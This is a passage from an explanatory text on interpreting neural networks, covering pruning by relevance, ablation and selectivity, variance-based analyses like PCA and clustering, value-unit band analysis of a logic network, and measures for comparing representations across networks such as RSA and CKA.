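The two columns agree on units 1 and 2 but not on unit 3. When unit 3's gate closes slightly, all four outputs fall. This increases the error for A and C by as much as it reduces the error for B and D, so the slope is zero. Closing the gate fully turns A and C off, and the small further improvement for B and D doesn't make up for that. The approximation therefore predicts the immediate effect of removal poorly. It is a better guide to whether the unit is necessary in the long run, because retraining could lower the threshold.

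#### The pruning loop

Skeletonization does include retraining. The loop has four steps:

1. Train the network until every output is close enough to its target.
2. Calculate the approximate relevance of each unit, averaged over recent training steps because it fluctuates.
3. Remove the unit with the lowest relevance.
4. Train again and repeat, until the network has reached a size chosen in advance.

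Mozer and Smolensky tested the measure on small problems with known answers. In one, the correct output depended entirely on input A, but inputs B and C were also correlated with the output, at 0.6 and 0.2. The trained weights from A, B and C were 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83, so someone looking at the weights would think the network needed all three. But the approximate relevances were 0.46, −0.03 and 0.01.

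In another problem, the output should be on when inputs A and B are both on (the rule) or when all four inputs are off (the exception). With two hidden units, one learned the rule and the other learned the exception. Over 100 runs, the average relevance was 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With the squared error, the averages were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranks the exception unit higher. The network learns the exception last, so the remaining error on the exception is larger and dominates the calculation. Removing the exception unit would leave a network that follows only the rule and gets 15 of the 16 inputs right.

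The third problem used drawings of trains, described by seven features. Either of two pairs of features is enough to tell eastbound from westbound trains, but the trained network used nearly all seven features. Skeletonization reduced them to one of the two correct pairs in all 100 runs, whereas choosing a pair at random would succeed 9.5% of the time (2 of 21 possible pairs).

Starting with spare hidden units and removing them later also helped learning. On a task where two inputs select which of four others to copy, networks with four hidden units failed in 17% of runs, while those that began with eight and shrank to four never failed. The advantage was less consistent on random pairs of inputs and outputs. The average failure rate fell from 17% to 8.3%, but on one of the ten training sets it rose from 38% to 55%.

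Mozer and Smolensky were surprised by how well networks worked after losing a unit, often without retraining. This robustness makes ablation harder to interpret. If we split hidden unit 2 of the four-input network into two copies with output weights of 5, fixing either copy at its mean leaves every output correct, but fixing both makes B and C wrong again. An analyst who tests one unit at a time would conclude that neither copy matters. The pruning loop partly avoids this mistake because it measures relevance again after each removal.

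### Whether selective units matter more

Much of the early work on hidden units looked for units that respond to one kind of input, such as the NETtalk unit that responded only to vowels. It seems natural to assume that such units are especially important, and Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption on image classifiers. They measured selectivity by comparing a unit's average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, with its average for all the others, μ_other:

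selectivity = (μ_max − μ_other) / (μ_max + μ_other)

A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to only one class scores 1. The researchers then set each unit (or each whole channel, in convolutional networks) to zero and measured the effect on the loss for test images.

In a network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity had a rank correlation of only 0.095 with the harm done by ablation. In an 11-layer classifier of small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less harm. Most of this negative relationship came from the early layers, and the later ones showed none. In a 50-layer ImageNet classifier, selective channels were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues also found that batch normalization, a common technique for stabilising training, reduces selectivity and makes networks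 more robust to ablation.

These results are evidence against judging a unit's general importance by its selectivity. They provide less evidence about whether the network uses the unit to recognise the class it responds to most. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so even if removing a unit made the network fail on every picture of one class, overall accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points.

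*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) examines each class separately and finds that some units are important for particular classes. It also compares removing units with removing random directions in activation space, obtained by rotating the axes. Removing a unit had more specialised effects, although the difference in overall accuracy was small.

Redundancy also complicates the comparison. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes work in which removing single units reproduced the result of Morcos and colleagues, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity helps. Ablation also can't show whether a network had to become selective. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that the networks did not need class-selective units, and that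 learning them sometimes made performance worse.

Later results from language models fit the view that selective units matter mainly for the inputs they respond to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) studies neurons that respond to one meaning of an ambiguous word. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating matched groups of other neurons. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons for one meaning made sentences with that meaning harder to predict and left sentences with the other meaning largely unaffected. But the changes were small in absolute terms, and in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters the effect was only 1.2 to 2.1 times that of ablating matched groups.

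A unit can also be very active without the network depending on it. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares two rankings of neurons in 17 language models and finds that they diverge. One ranks neurons by how strongly they respond to a language, and the other by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates their effect on the loss.

### Variance and importance

Clustering and PCA emphasise the features with the largest variance, which is a reasonable shortcut only if the network relies most on those features. Suppose a hidden layer represents two yes-or-no features, one as ±3 on the first unit and the other as ±1 on the second. If the output weights are 1 and 3, both features change the output unit's sum by the same amount, but the first has 90% of the variance.

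#### Two features learned equally well

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed that ordinary training produces such imbalances. One of their networks received 32 binary inputs and was trained to output two independent features. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to output both perfectly on new examples.

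Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, measured how much of the variance in the last hidden layer each feature could explain. The easy feature explained over 50% and the hard one around 5%. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, which matched the two values of the easy feature. The hard feature was not visible in the plot.

We can work out roughly what this does to clustering. If a feature is on for half the inputs and explains a share s of the variance, the average squared distance between inputs that differ on it, divided by the average for inputs that agree, is

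(1 + s) / (1 − s)

The ratio is 3 for a share of 50% and 1.1 for a share of 5%. A cluster tree would therefore divide the inputs by the easy feature and probably scatter the two values of the hard feature across its lower branches. This resembles the case of Bullinaria's exception words, which the network pronounced correctly although the tree misplaced them.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed by intervention that the network uses both features. For each feature, they calculated the average difference in hidden activity between inputs with and without it, then added this difference to individual activity patterns or subtracted it. Moving along the easy feature's direction reversed every easy answer without affecting any hard one. Moving along the hard feature's direction reversed every hard answer without affecting any easy one, unless the change was extremely large. Reversing the hard answers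 took a smaller change than reversing the easy ones, as we would expect if the output weights compensate for the hard feature's weaker signal.

They also kept only the largest principal components and ran the rest of the network using only those. Two components were enough for the network to answer perfectly about the easy feature, but its answers about the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four.

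The imbalance comes partly from the order in which the network learns the features. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. A nonlinear feature can also take several forms in the hidden layer, which spreads its variance over more directions. The gap disappeared when the hard feature was trained first and the analysis counted every pattern of its four inputs. In a separate experiment, features on for 10% of the examples took up less variance than equally difficult features on for 50%, although the network computed both perfectly.

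The easy feature could already be decoded from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy, so the most prominent structure in a PCA plot may be the part that needed the least learning.

Networks don't always represent simple features more strongly than hard ones. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly. Residual image networks trained on pictures of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour more easily.

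#### An elephant in the hidden layer

Lampinen and colleagues studied the representations that training tends to produce. Braun and colleagues asked which ones are possible. In a two-layer linear network, the output is W₂W₁x and the hidden pattern is W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q,

W₂W₁x = (W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x

The network on the right computes the same function, but Q stretches or turns its hidden patterns. The hidden layer can also carry differences between inputs that are irrelevant to the task, as long as the output weights cancel them.

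Braun and colleagues illustrate this freedom with a network that learns the positions of items in a hierarchy. They chose weights that solve the task perfectly while the hidden patterns of the items form the outline of an elephant. They also adjusted a ReLU network of 1,024 hidden units, trained on handwritten digits, until its activations for 1,024 images, laid out as a picture, showed two elephants. Its predicted classes for the whole training set did not change.

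Nobody should expect ordinary training to draw elephants. Before the adjustment, the digit network had started from small weights and had learned a representation that reflected the classes. Braun and colleagues also explain why linear networks that tolerate noise in their weights have so little of this freedom. Such noise favours solutions that minimise

‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Noise in the output weights does more damage when the hidden activations are large, and noise in the input weights does more damage when the output weights are large. Small values for both leave no room for irrelevant patterns, and the training data then determine all the similarities between hidden patterns. In the hierarchy task, these similarities match the hierarchy. A cluster tree is thus more likely to reflect the task if something during training kept the activations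 and weights small.

#### Variance in language models

The imbalance is much more extreme in some language models. In *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, Quemy (2026) reports that two directions hold 90% of the variance in the final layer of GPT-2. Removing the variation along both of them did no harm on a sample passage. Quemy also added small changes of equal size to the final layer and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. Changes along the eight directions of greatest variance moved the probabilities by 0.12 nats (a unit of difference between probability distributions), and changes along random directions moved them by 0.56. Changes along directions chosen for their effect on the output moved them by 6.0, but a large effect is expected from directions chosen that way, so the comparison between high-variance and random directions is more informative.

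Keeping only the top 32 principal components, which hold 99% of the variance, raised GPT-2's perplexity from 29.3 to 269. This is weaker evidence, despite the apparently larger effect, because keeping the 32 directions that most affect the output scores still raised perplexity to 236. Most of the increase therefore came from keeping so few directions, not from choosing them by variance.

The mismatch also depends on the model. In the final layers of Pythia and Qwen models, the variance is spread across many directions, and selecting directions by variance worked about as well as selecting them by their effect on the scores.

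Both large and small principal components can be important to a network's performance. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports an experiment that fixed components one at a time in a recurrent network that had to track its location and stop for a reward. Components 1, 2 and 4 were necessary for the task. The sixth component, with 4.1% of the variance, was nearly indispensable when no cue marked the reward, and fixing it reduced performance on those trials by 93%. The third component mattered only when the network moved at speeds outside its training range, so an ablation on familiar inputs would have missed its role.

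### Comparing statistics and interventions on one model

Several papers from 2026 select units or directions by a statistical method and then test them in the same model. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) uses PCA to find neurons associated with roles in a sentence, such as who did something and when. It then sets those neurons' weights to zero and trains the models further on a task about these roles.

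Removing the "time" neurons lowered the score for time by 2.4% to 4.9% at every model size. Removing the neurons for place and manner had almost no effect. Removing the "agent" neurons hurt the two smaller models but improved the score for agents in the two larger ones, by 1.9% and 14.4%. The models could have compensated during the extra training, so the small effects don't show that the original models didn't use those neurons. The improvements in the larger models are harder to reconcile with the idea that the "agent" neurons helped those models.

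A probe can find directions that have no effect. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) compares ordinary linear regression with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, on Llama-2-7B. The ordinary probe fitted its own data best, but changing the activations along its direction left the intervention error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The best ridge probe reduced the error to 7.1. The activations varied much less along the ordinary probe's direction than along the useful ones. An analyst who ignores variance because of the GPT-2 results could easily end up with directions like this.

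Whether the network uses a structure can also depend on which behaviour we measure. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) studies a language model that mentions several candidate answers while reasoning. The researchers replaced the hidden activity just before the model mentioned one candidate with the activity from just before it mentioned another. This activity clearly controlled which candidate the model mentioned next, but not its final answer. The next candidate changed to match the replacement in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the activity came from a random position. The final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, almost the same as without any intervention.

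### What interventions miss

Statistical analysis is useful partly because it takes less compute than testing every group of units. A layer with 100 hidden units has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and nobody can ablate every group that might matter. Clustering or PCA needs only one set of recorded activations and can suggest which groups to try. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives similar advice about probes, which take little compute to run on every layer, while interventions take a lot. A good probe result led to a working intervention in one of its models, Chameleon-7B, but not in another, BAGEL, so the intervention is still necessary.

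Gradients can also narrow the search. Attribution patching, a modern relative of Mozer and Smolensky's approximation, uses them to estimate the effect of changing each neuron. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) used this method to choose the top 0.1% of neurons for each of 46 tasks, then tested them directly by ablation. Removing neurons chosen for one language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

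Ablation can also mislead, because the rest of the network may compensate for a missing unit even if no other unit is an exact copy of it. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) finds that later layers can recover from damage to earlier ones. A small drop in performance then shows that the network can perform nearly as well without the unit, but not that the intact network made no use of it.

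Effects of single neurons in a large model can also be too small to measure. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons by ablation on two separate halves of its data. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.059, barely above chance. For groups of 100 neurons, the correlation rose to 0.781. Removing a whole group had a positive effect for 90% of the 50 groups tested, but the individual effects of a group's neurons added up to a negative number for all 50. Adding up individual effects can therefore give the wrong sign as well as the wrong size for a group's effect.

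Intervening doesn't remove the bias towards features with high variance either. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose what to change by using PCA, clustering or regression, so features that those methods miss don't get tested. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the others, which makes that feature look like the only mechanism when it is one of several. Lampinen and colleagues don't recommend ignoring variance, because most directions in a hidden layer may be noise. In their two-feature network, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer are relevant to the output.

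They suggest starting from a complete description of what the network does. In the same network, changing the easy direction reverses all the easy answers and leaves all the hard ones unchanged. An analyst who had listed both tasks beforehand would see that the large clusters can't explain the hard answers and know to keep looking.

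## Can such analyses state everything a network has learned?

Researchers can list a small network's outputs, but they usually want a shorter, more general statement of what the network has learned. Linguists call such a statement a competence theory. It leaves out how the system computes its outputs, just as the rules of addition describe a calculator's correct answers without describing its circuits.

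In 1990 the philosopher Andy Clark argued that the closest thing to a competence theory for a neural network is a cluster analysis in which an analyst has given every branch of the tree a meaning.

### Explanation from the bottom up

Clark developed this view in his 1993 book *Associative Engines*. In a review, Green (1994) explains that Clark reverses the usual order of explanation in cognitive science. Classical researchers, such as Chomskyan linguists, start with abstract principles and then look for mechanisms that could carry them out. Connectionists first train a network to reproduce the surface facts of a domain, then use cluster analysis and PCA to find principles that describe its performance. Green asks why anyone who didn't already favour connectionism would assume that the mechanism must be connectionist. His question is fair when networks are used as models of people, but it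 leaves open how well cluster analysis describes the network itself.

The psychologist Michael McCloskey argued in 1991 that if researchers cannot interpret a trained network in detail, it is not a theory of human cognition, a simulation of a theory, or a demonstration of a theoretical point. His argument is hard to dismiss, because a person who reads aloud reproduces the facts about reading, as a network can, but is not a theory of reading.

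Hanson and Burr argued in 1990 that connectionist models are distinctive because researchers can use them to study how learning and representation affect each other. An analysis can help with that even if it leaves out much of what the network has learned.

By 1993 Clark was more cautious too. Green reports that Clark warned against treating the statistical analyses as the real explanation, because they miss important facts about how the system changes over time.

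### A network that learned logic

A natural test of the strong claim is a task that already has a competence theory, such as logic, whose rules are known exactly. In 1995 Berkeley and colleagues trained a network on 576 short arguments that Bechtel and Abrahamsen had devised, such as "If A then B; A; therefore B". The network had 14 input units, 10 hidden units and three output units, and it had to identify each argument's type and whether it was valid.

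Its units were "value units", which respond most strongly to one particular summed input:

h = exp(−π(s − μ)²)

Here s is the summed input and μ is the value of s at which the unit is most active. The activation is 1 when s equals μ and falls towards 0 on both sides, following a Gaussian curve.

Berkeley, in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?*, describes the analysis in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the task.
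2. Freeze the weights, present all the training inputs again and record each hidden unit's activation.
3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit. Every input is a dot whose horizontal position shows the activation. A random vertical shift keeps the dots from overlapping.
4. Look for bands, which are groups of dots with gaps between them.
5. Find each band's "definite features". A definite feature is either an input bit that has the same value throughout the band, or a pair of bits that are always equal or always opposite.

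Most of the bands had definite features. Hidden unit 8 was the clearest case:

| Band | Number of inputs | Mean activation | Connective in the first premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | if … then |
| C | 192 | 0.82 | not both … and |

Berkeley calls this unit a connective detector. Most of the others were harder to label as a whole, because their bands had different and often complicated features. In hidden unit 3, 456 inputs fell into a band near zero with no definite features. Another 86 fell into a band near 1. In all of these, the first letter of the first premise was also the letter of the conclusion, and the second was also the letter of the second premise. A band of 12 inputs at 0.81 added specific requirements about the connective and about which letters were negated. (The three bands add up to 554 inputs, so 22 are missing from this count.)

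Berkeley and colleagues then looked at the bands together. Every valid argument of the form called modus ponens ("If A then B; A; therefore B") produced the same combination of ten bands. The features of those bands make up a rule:

- The connective is "if … then".
- The first letter of the first premise is also the letter of the second premise.
- Those two letters are both negated or both not negated.
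- The second letter of the first premise is also the letter of the conclusion.

The textbook rule also requires the letters in the last line to agree in negation. Berkeley explains that the network did not need this condition because the training set was so restricted.

This rule is about as close to Clark's proposal as one could hope for, since it describes what the network has learned in the vocabulary of logic, without referring to hidden units.

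#### Weaknesses of the bands

The method depends on the activation function, and Berkeley says it was designed specifically for value units. A value unit's activation is above 0.9 only when its summed input is within about 0.18 of the preferred value, so the inputs in such a band are likely to have something in common. A logistic unit's activation is above 0.9 for any sum above 2.2, which many unrelated inputs could produce.

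Definite features also describe what the inputs in a band share, which may not be what the unit responds to. If two input bits were equal throughout the training set, their equality would be a definite feature of every band, even for a unit with zero weights from both bits.

The search can also miss a band whose inputs follow a simple rule. Suppose a value unit has three binary inputs, each with a weight of 0.5, and a preferred value of 0.5. Only the inputs with an even number of ones (000, 011, 101 and 110) give it an activation of 0.46, so they form a band. But no bit is constant within the band, and no two bits are always equal or always opposite, so an analyst following step 5 would report no definite features.

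The bands also do not show how much the output units depend on each distinction. In hidden unit 8, "or" and "if … then" differ by 0.08, while "if … then" and "not both … and" differ by 0.71. The second difference changes an output unit's sum almost nine times as much as the first, whatever the outgoing weight. The output units may therefore use hidden unit 8 mainly to recognise "not both … and".

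Berkeley used the bands to dispute Smolensky's proposal that networks work with "subsymbols", the activities of single units, which are finer than the symbols of ordinary computer programs. Berkeley argued that the dots in hidden unit 8's plot stand for connectives, so they already count as symbols on one common definition. They fail a stricter definition, which also requires symbols to combine with one another. Piercey and Dawson (1999), in *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, call Berkeley's conclusion premature and argue that value-unit networks illustrate how symbolic and subsymbolic processing differ. In coarse coding, each unit responds to a broad range of inputs, so it takes several units together to identify a particular input. The modus ponens result fits this description, since the rule came from ten bands taken together.

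### When have two networks learned the same thing?

A competence theory should apply to more than one network. Two people who understand modus ponens know the same rule, even though their brains differ in many details. An analyst therefore needs a way to tell whether two hidden layers represent the same things.

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that an activation pattern's content (what it represents) depends on its position in activation space. In Churchland's early examples, reviewed in Townsend's *Representation in Neural Networks* (2023), each axis stands for a property, and a pattern's position along the axis shows how much of that property is present. Two patterns have the same content if they occupy the same position.

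Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that comparing two networks' hidden-unit spaces only works if the spaces have the same axes. Different networks have different weights and often different numbers of hidden units, so their axes don't correspond. To match them, an analyst would first have to know which axes mean the same thing, which Fodor and Lepore called "just the old semantic identity problem back again".

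Churchland then changed his account so that content depends on where patterns lie relative to one another. He represented each category by a prototype, the average pattern of its members, and compared the distances between prototypes in two networks:

similarity = 1 − average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′)

Here AB is the distance between prototypes A and B in the first network, and A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the second. This measure depends on overall scale, so if one network's patterns are an exact copy of the other's at twice the size, the similarity is only 0.67.

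#### Comparing distances

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, give a simpler answer to Fodor and Lepore. They calculate the Euclidean distance between every pair of activation patterns in each network, which gives m(m − 1)/2 distances for m inputs, and correlate the two networks' lists of distances. Moving, rotating or reflecting a network's patterns doesn't change the distances, and a uniform change of scale doesn't change the correlation. The two networks can have different numbers of hidden units.

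Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The input was the light that a sample reflected at different wavelengths. They compared four ways of encoding it, which they liken to species with different senses. The "real" encoding gave each reading as a number between 0 and 1, the binary encoding gave it as eight bits, and the Gaussian encoding spread it over five units. The "sequential" encoding gave only the sample's position in a list ordered by colour.

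| Comparison | Correlation between distances |
|---|---|
| Networks with the same encoding and three hidden units | Above 0.87 |
| Networks with binary, real and Gaussian encodings | Above 0.8 |
| Networks with 3 to 10 hidden units and the same encoding | 0.93 on average |
| Hidden patterns and inputs, real encoding | 0.23 on average |
| Hidden patterns and inputs, sequential encoding | 0.33 on average |
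| Networks with real and sequential encodings, second experiment | About 0.3 |

Networks with the same input encoding developed very similar hidden layers that were not copies of the inputs. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could compare the hidden layers of two networks.

The evidence about different senses is weaker. The real and Gaussian encodings had nearly identical distances to begin with, and the binary encoding correlated with both at about 0.6. Only the sequential encoding was very different, and its networks agreed poorly with the others in the second experiment. Laakso and Cottrell suggest shorter training was the most likely reason. But the sequential networks agreed with one another at 0.93 after the same short training, so the encoding may well have mattered.

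#### High correlations without the same structure

Townsend repeated the colour experiments with consistent results, then trained new networks to recognise faces in two sets of photographs, one showing 10 people and the other 15. He compared the distances between all photographs, between the prototypes for different people, and between photographs of the same person.

| Hidden units | Photographs | All distances | Between prototypes | Within one person |
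|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 people | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 15 people | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 5 to 25 | 10 people | 0.83 | 0.07 | Below 0.1 |
| 5 to 25 | 15 people | 0.74 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

In the smaller networks, the correlation over all distances is high even though the networks disagree almost completely about which people look alike. This can happen because both networks put photographs of the same person close together and photographs of different people far apart. The set of 10 people has 80 photographs, so 280 of the 3,160 pairs show the same person twice. If the distances within each kind of pair varied independently in the two networks, with a standard deviation of 13% of the gap between the average distances for the two kinds, the overall correlation would still be 0.83. The overall correlation therefore shows little more than that both networks learned to tell the people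 apart.

The larger networks also have similar prototypes. This may only reflect the photographs, which were the same for every network compared. Thornton's objection to cluster trees is similar.

Townsend's colour networks give Churchland's view more support, because they developed consistent structures that depended on the task and matched the relations in human colour judgements.

### Matching individual units

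The axes of different networks correspond for some units, although Fodor and Lepore's objection assumes that they don't. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same architecture from different random weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the test images correctly. Since units can change places without affecting the output, Li and colleagues looked for each unit's counterpart by correlating activations over the same images.

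They matched units in two ways. The first paired each unit with its most correlated counterpart in the other network, even if another unit was already paired with it. The second used each counterpart only once and maximised the total correlation. In the first layer, correlations under the first method ranged from near 1 for the best pairs to about 0.3 for the worst. Many units therefore had an almost exact counterpart, while others seemed specific to one network.

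The two methods agreed for most units, but when they differed, the one-to-one match was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that networks may use different numbers of units for the same purpose. If one network uses six units for faces and another uses five, one of the six has to be paired with a nearly unrelated unit. Further tests indicated that networks share small groups of dimensions but divide them among individual units differently. A label for one unit may therefore apply to its match in another network, but analysts have to check each case.

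### Similarity measures and their reliability

Comparing distances is also useful in neuroscience, where researchers usually can't match individual units in a model to individual recordings from a brain. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) proposed representational similarity analysis (RSA), a general framework for relating brain activity, behaviour and computational models. For each system, a researcher calculates how much the responses differ between the two stimuli in each pair, then compares the systems' tables of differences.

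A table of distances between hidden patterns leaves out what each neuron does. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* describes this as an abstraction that makes direct comparison possible. It adds that the table captures the information available in any linear projection if the noise is equal in all directions. But the table doesn't show which projection the rest of the network uses, so two networks with the same hidden patterns get a perfect similarity score even if their outputs differ.

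The opposite error is also possible. In the four-input example, we can split hidden unit 2 into 25 copies, each with an output weight of 0.4. The network's output stays the same for every input, but the correlation between the old and new distances is −0.01, which means almost no similarity by Laakso and Cottrell's measure.

Another measure gives a different answer for the same pair. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts from the two activation tables X and Y, with each column shifted to a mean of zero:

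CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result ranges from 0 to 1 and is 0.53 for the original and split networks. Both scores are correct, because splitting the unit does change the geometry.

The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, a commentary on this problem, describes CKA as the de facto standard in machine learning but criticises the literature for being full of competing measures. It says researchers still lack a clear answer to what it means for two neural systems to be alike.

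Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing pairwise differences cannot capture the shape of a representational space, and they turn to topological methods. For example, one network might arrange hues in a closed ring and another in a ring with a small gap. Nearly all the distances between hues would be similar in the two networks, even though only the first ring is unbroken.

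Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how representational similarity analysis (RSA) can produce contradictory findings when researchers draw the wrong conclusions about mechanisms from it. Similarly, Braun and colleagues found in 2026 that linear networks could compute the same function with different representations, or different functions with the same representation. A high RSA score is best read as a sign that two networks' representations have similar geometry, and showing that the networks work alike requires separate evidence.

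### What the descriptions leave out

#### How one state leads to the next

Clark's warning about change over time applies most clearly to recurrent networks. Suppose one network has a single hidden unit that switches between 0 and 1 whenever the input is 1, and so tracks whether the number of ones is odd. In another, the hidden unit copies the latest input. On random strings of zeros and ones, each unit is at 0 half the time and at 1 half the time, so a plot of the recorded states looks the same for both networks, although they compute different things.

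A description of a network's states alone cannot, even in principle, state everything the network has learned, because it omits the transitions between them. An analyst can add the transitions, as Elman did by tracing paths through activation space, and the weights and update equations define every transition exactly. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019) call the similar view of the brain as a dynamical system both fundamental and complete. For an artificial network, however, the full equations only restate the network, so although they are complete, they are not the shorter statement that Clark was looking for.

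#### Inputs nobody tested

Trees and component plots describe the inputs that the analyst recorded. The logic task has three connectives and four places for a letter, each of which can hold any of four letters, negated or not. That allows 3 × 8⁴ = 12,288 arguments, and the 576 in the training set are less than 5% of them. The network might accept "If A then B; A; therefore not B" as valid, because nothing in its version of modus ponens requires the conclusion to agree in negation with the premises.

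The limit here is practical, because a computer could run the other 11,712 arguments in moments. It is more serious for NETtalk, where seven positions with 29 possible symbols each allow about 17 billion windows, though most would never occur in English. If a recurrent network accepts strings of any length, no finite set of recordings can cover all its inputs, so methods based on samples are limited in principle.

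A network's weights can sometimes show how it will respond to inputs that nobody has tested. In the mirror-symmetry network, the pattern of weights explains why every symmetrical row switches the output on, without anyone having to try each row. A weight diagram covers untested inputs only if someone can work out what the weights imply for them.

#### Exceptions

Averaging over a category hides its exceptions, so a tree built from category averages cannot show them. A tree built from individual inputs can, and its limits are mostly practical. Bullinaria's tree misplaced the exceptions "give" and "pint", but his projections of the output weights did not.

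A complete account would have to list each exception that no rule covers. If a network has learned thousands of irregular words, a full statement of its knowledge may be almost as long as a dictionary. A better statistical method wouldn't remove this limit, because it comes from the task.

#### The labels

Clustering groups patterns, and the analyst then names the group "vowels" or "animate nouns". Distances alone don't even determine which pattern belongs to which input. In the four-input example, all the distances between activation patterns stay the same if we swap A with D and B with C, even though A switches the output on and D leaves it off. There are therefore two ways to match the structures, whereas Churchland expected that there would generally be only one. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this problem by labelling each pattern with the input that produced it.

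Experiments can help researchers choose between rival labels. If a group could be labelled either "front vowels" or "vowels usually spelled with e or i", a researcher can find sounds that fit only one label and record the network's response to them. The researcher can also use ablation to test whether the network's output depends on the grouping.

Whether the group represents vowels is a harder question. Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, complains that Clark never explains what makes a hidden pattern represent something. Training changes the patterns gradually, and Stich asks when they start to represent, whether they can do so to a greater or lesser degree, and what would count as misrepresentation. He mentions, without endorsing it, William Ramsey's suggestion that the notion of representation has no real explanatory role in connectionist theories.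 More recordings would not settle this, because the dispute is about what "represent" means. An analyst can still report which inputs fall into a group and what happens to the output when the group's activity changes, since neither depends on the answer.
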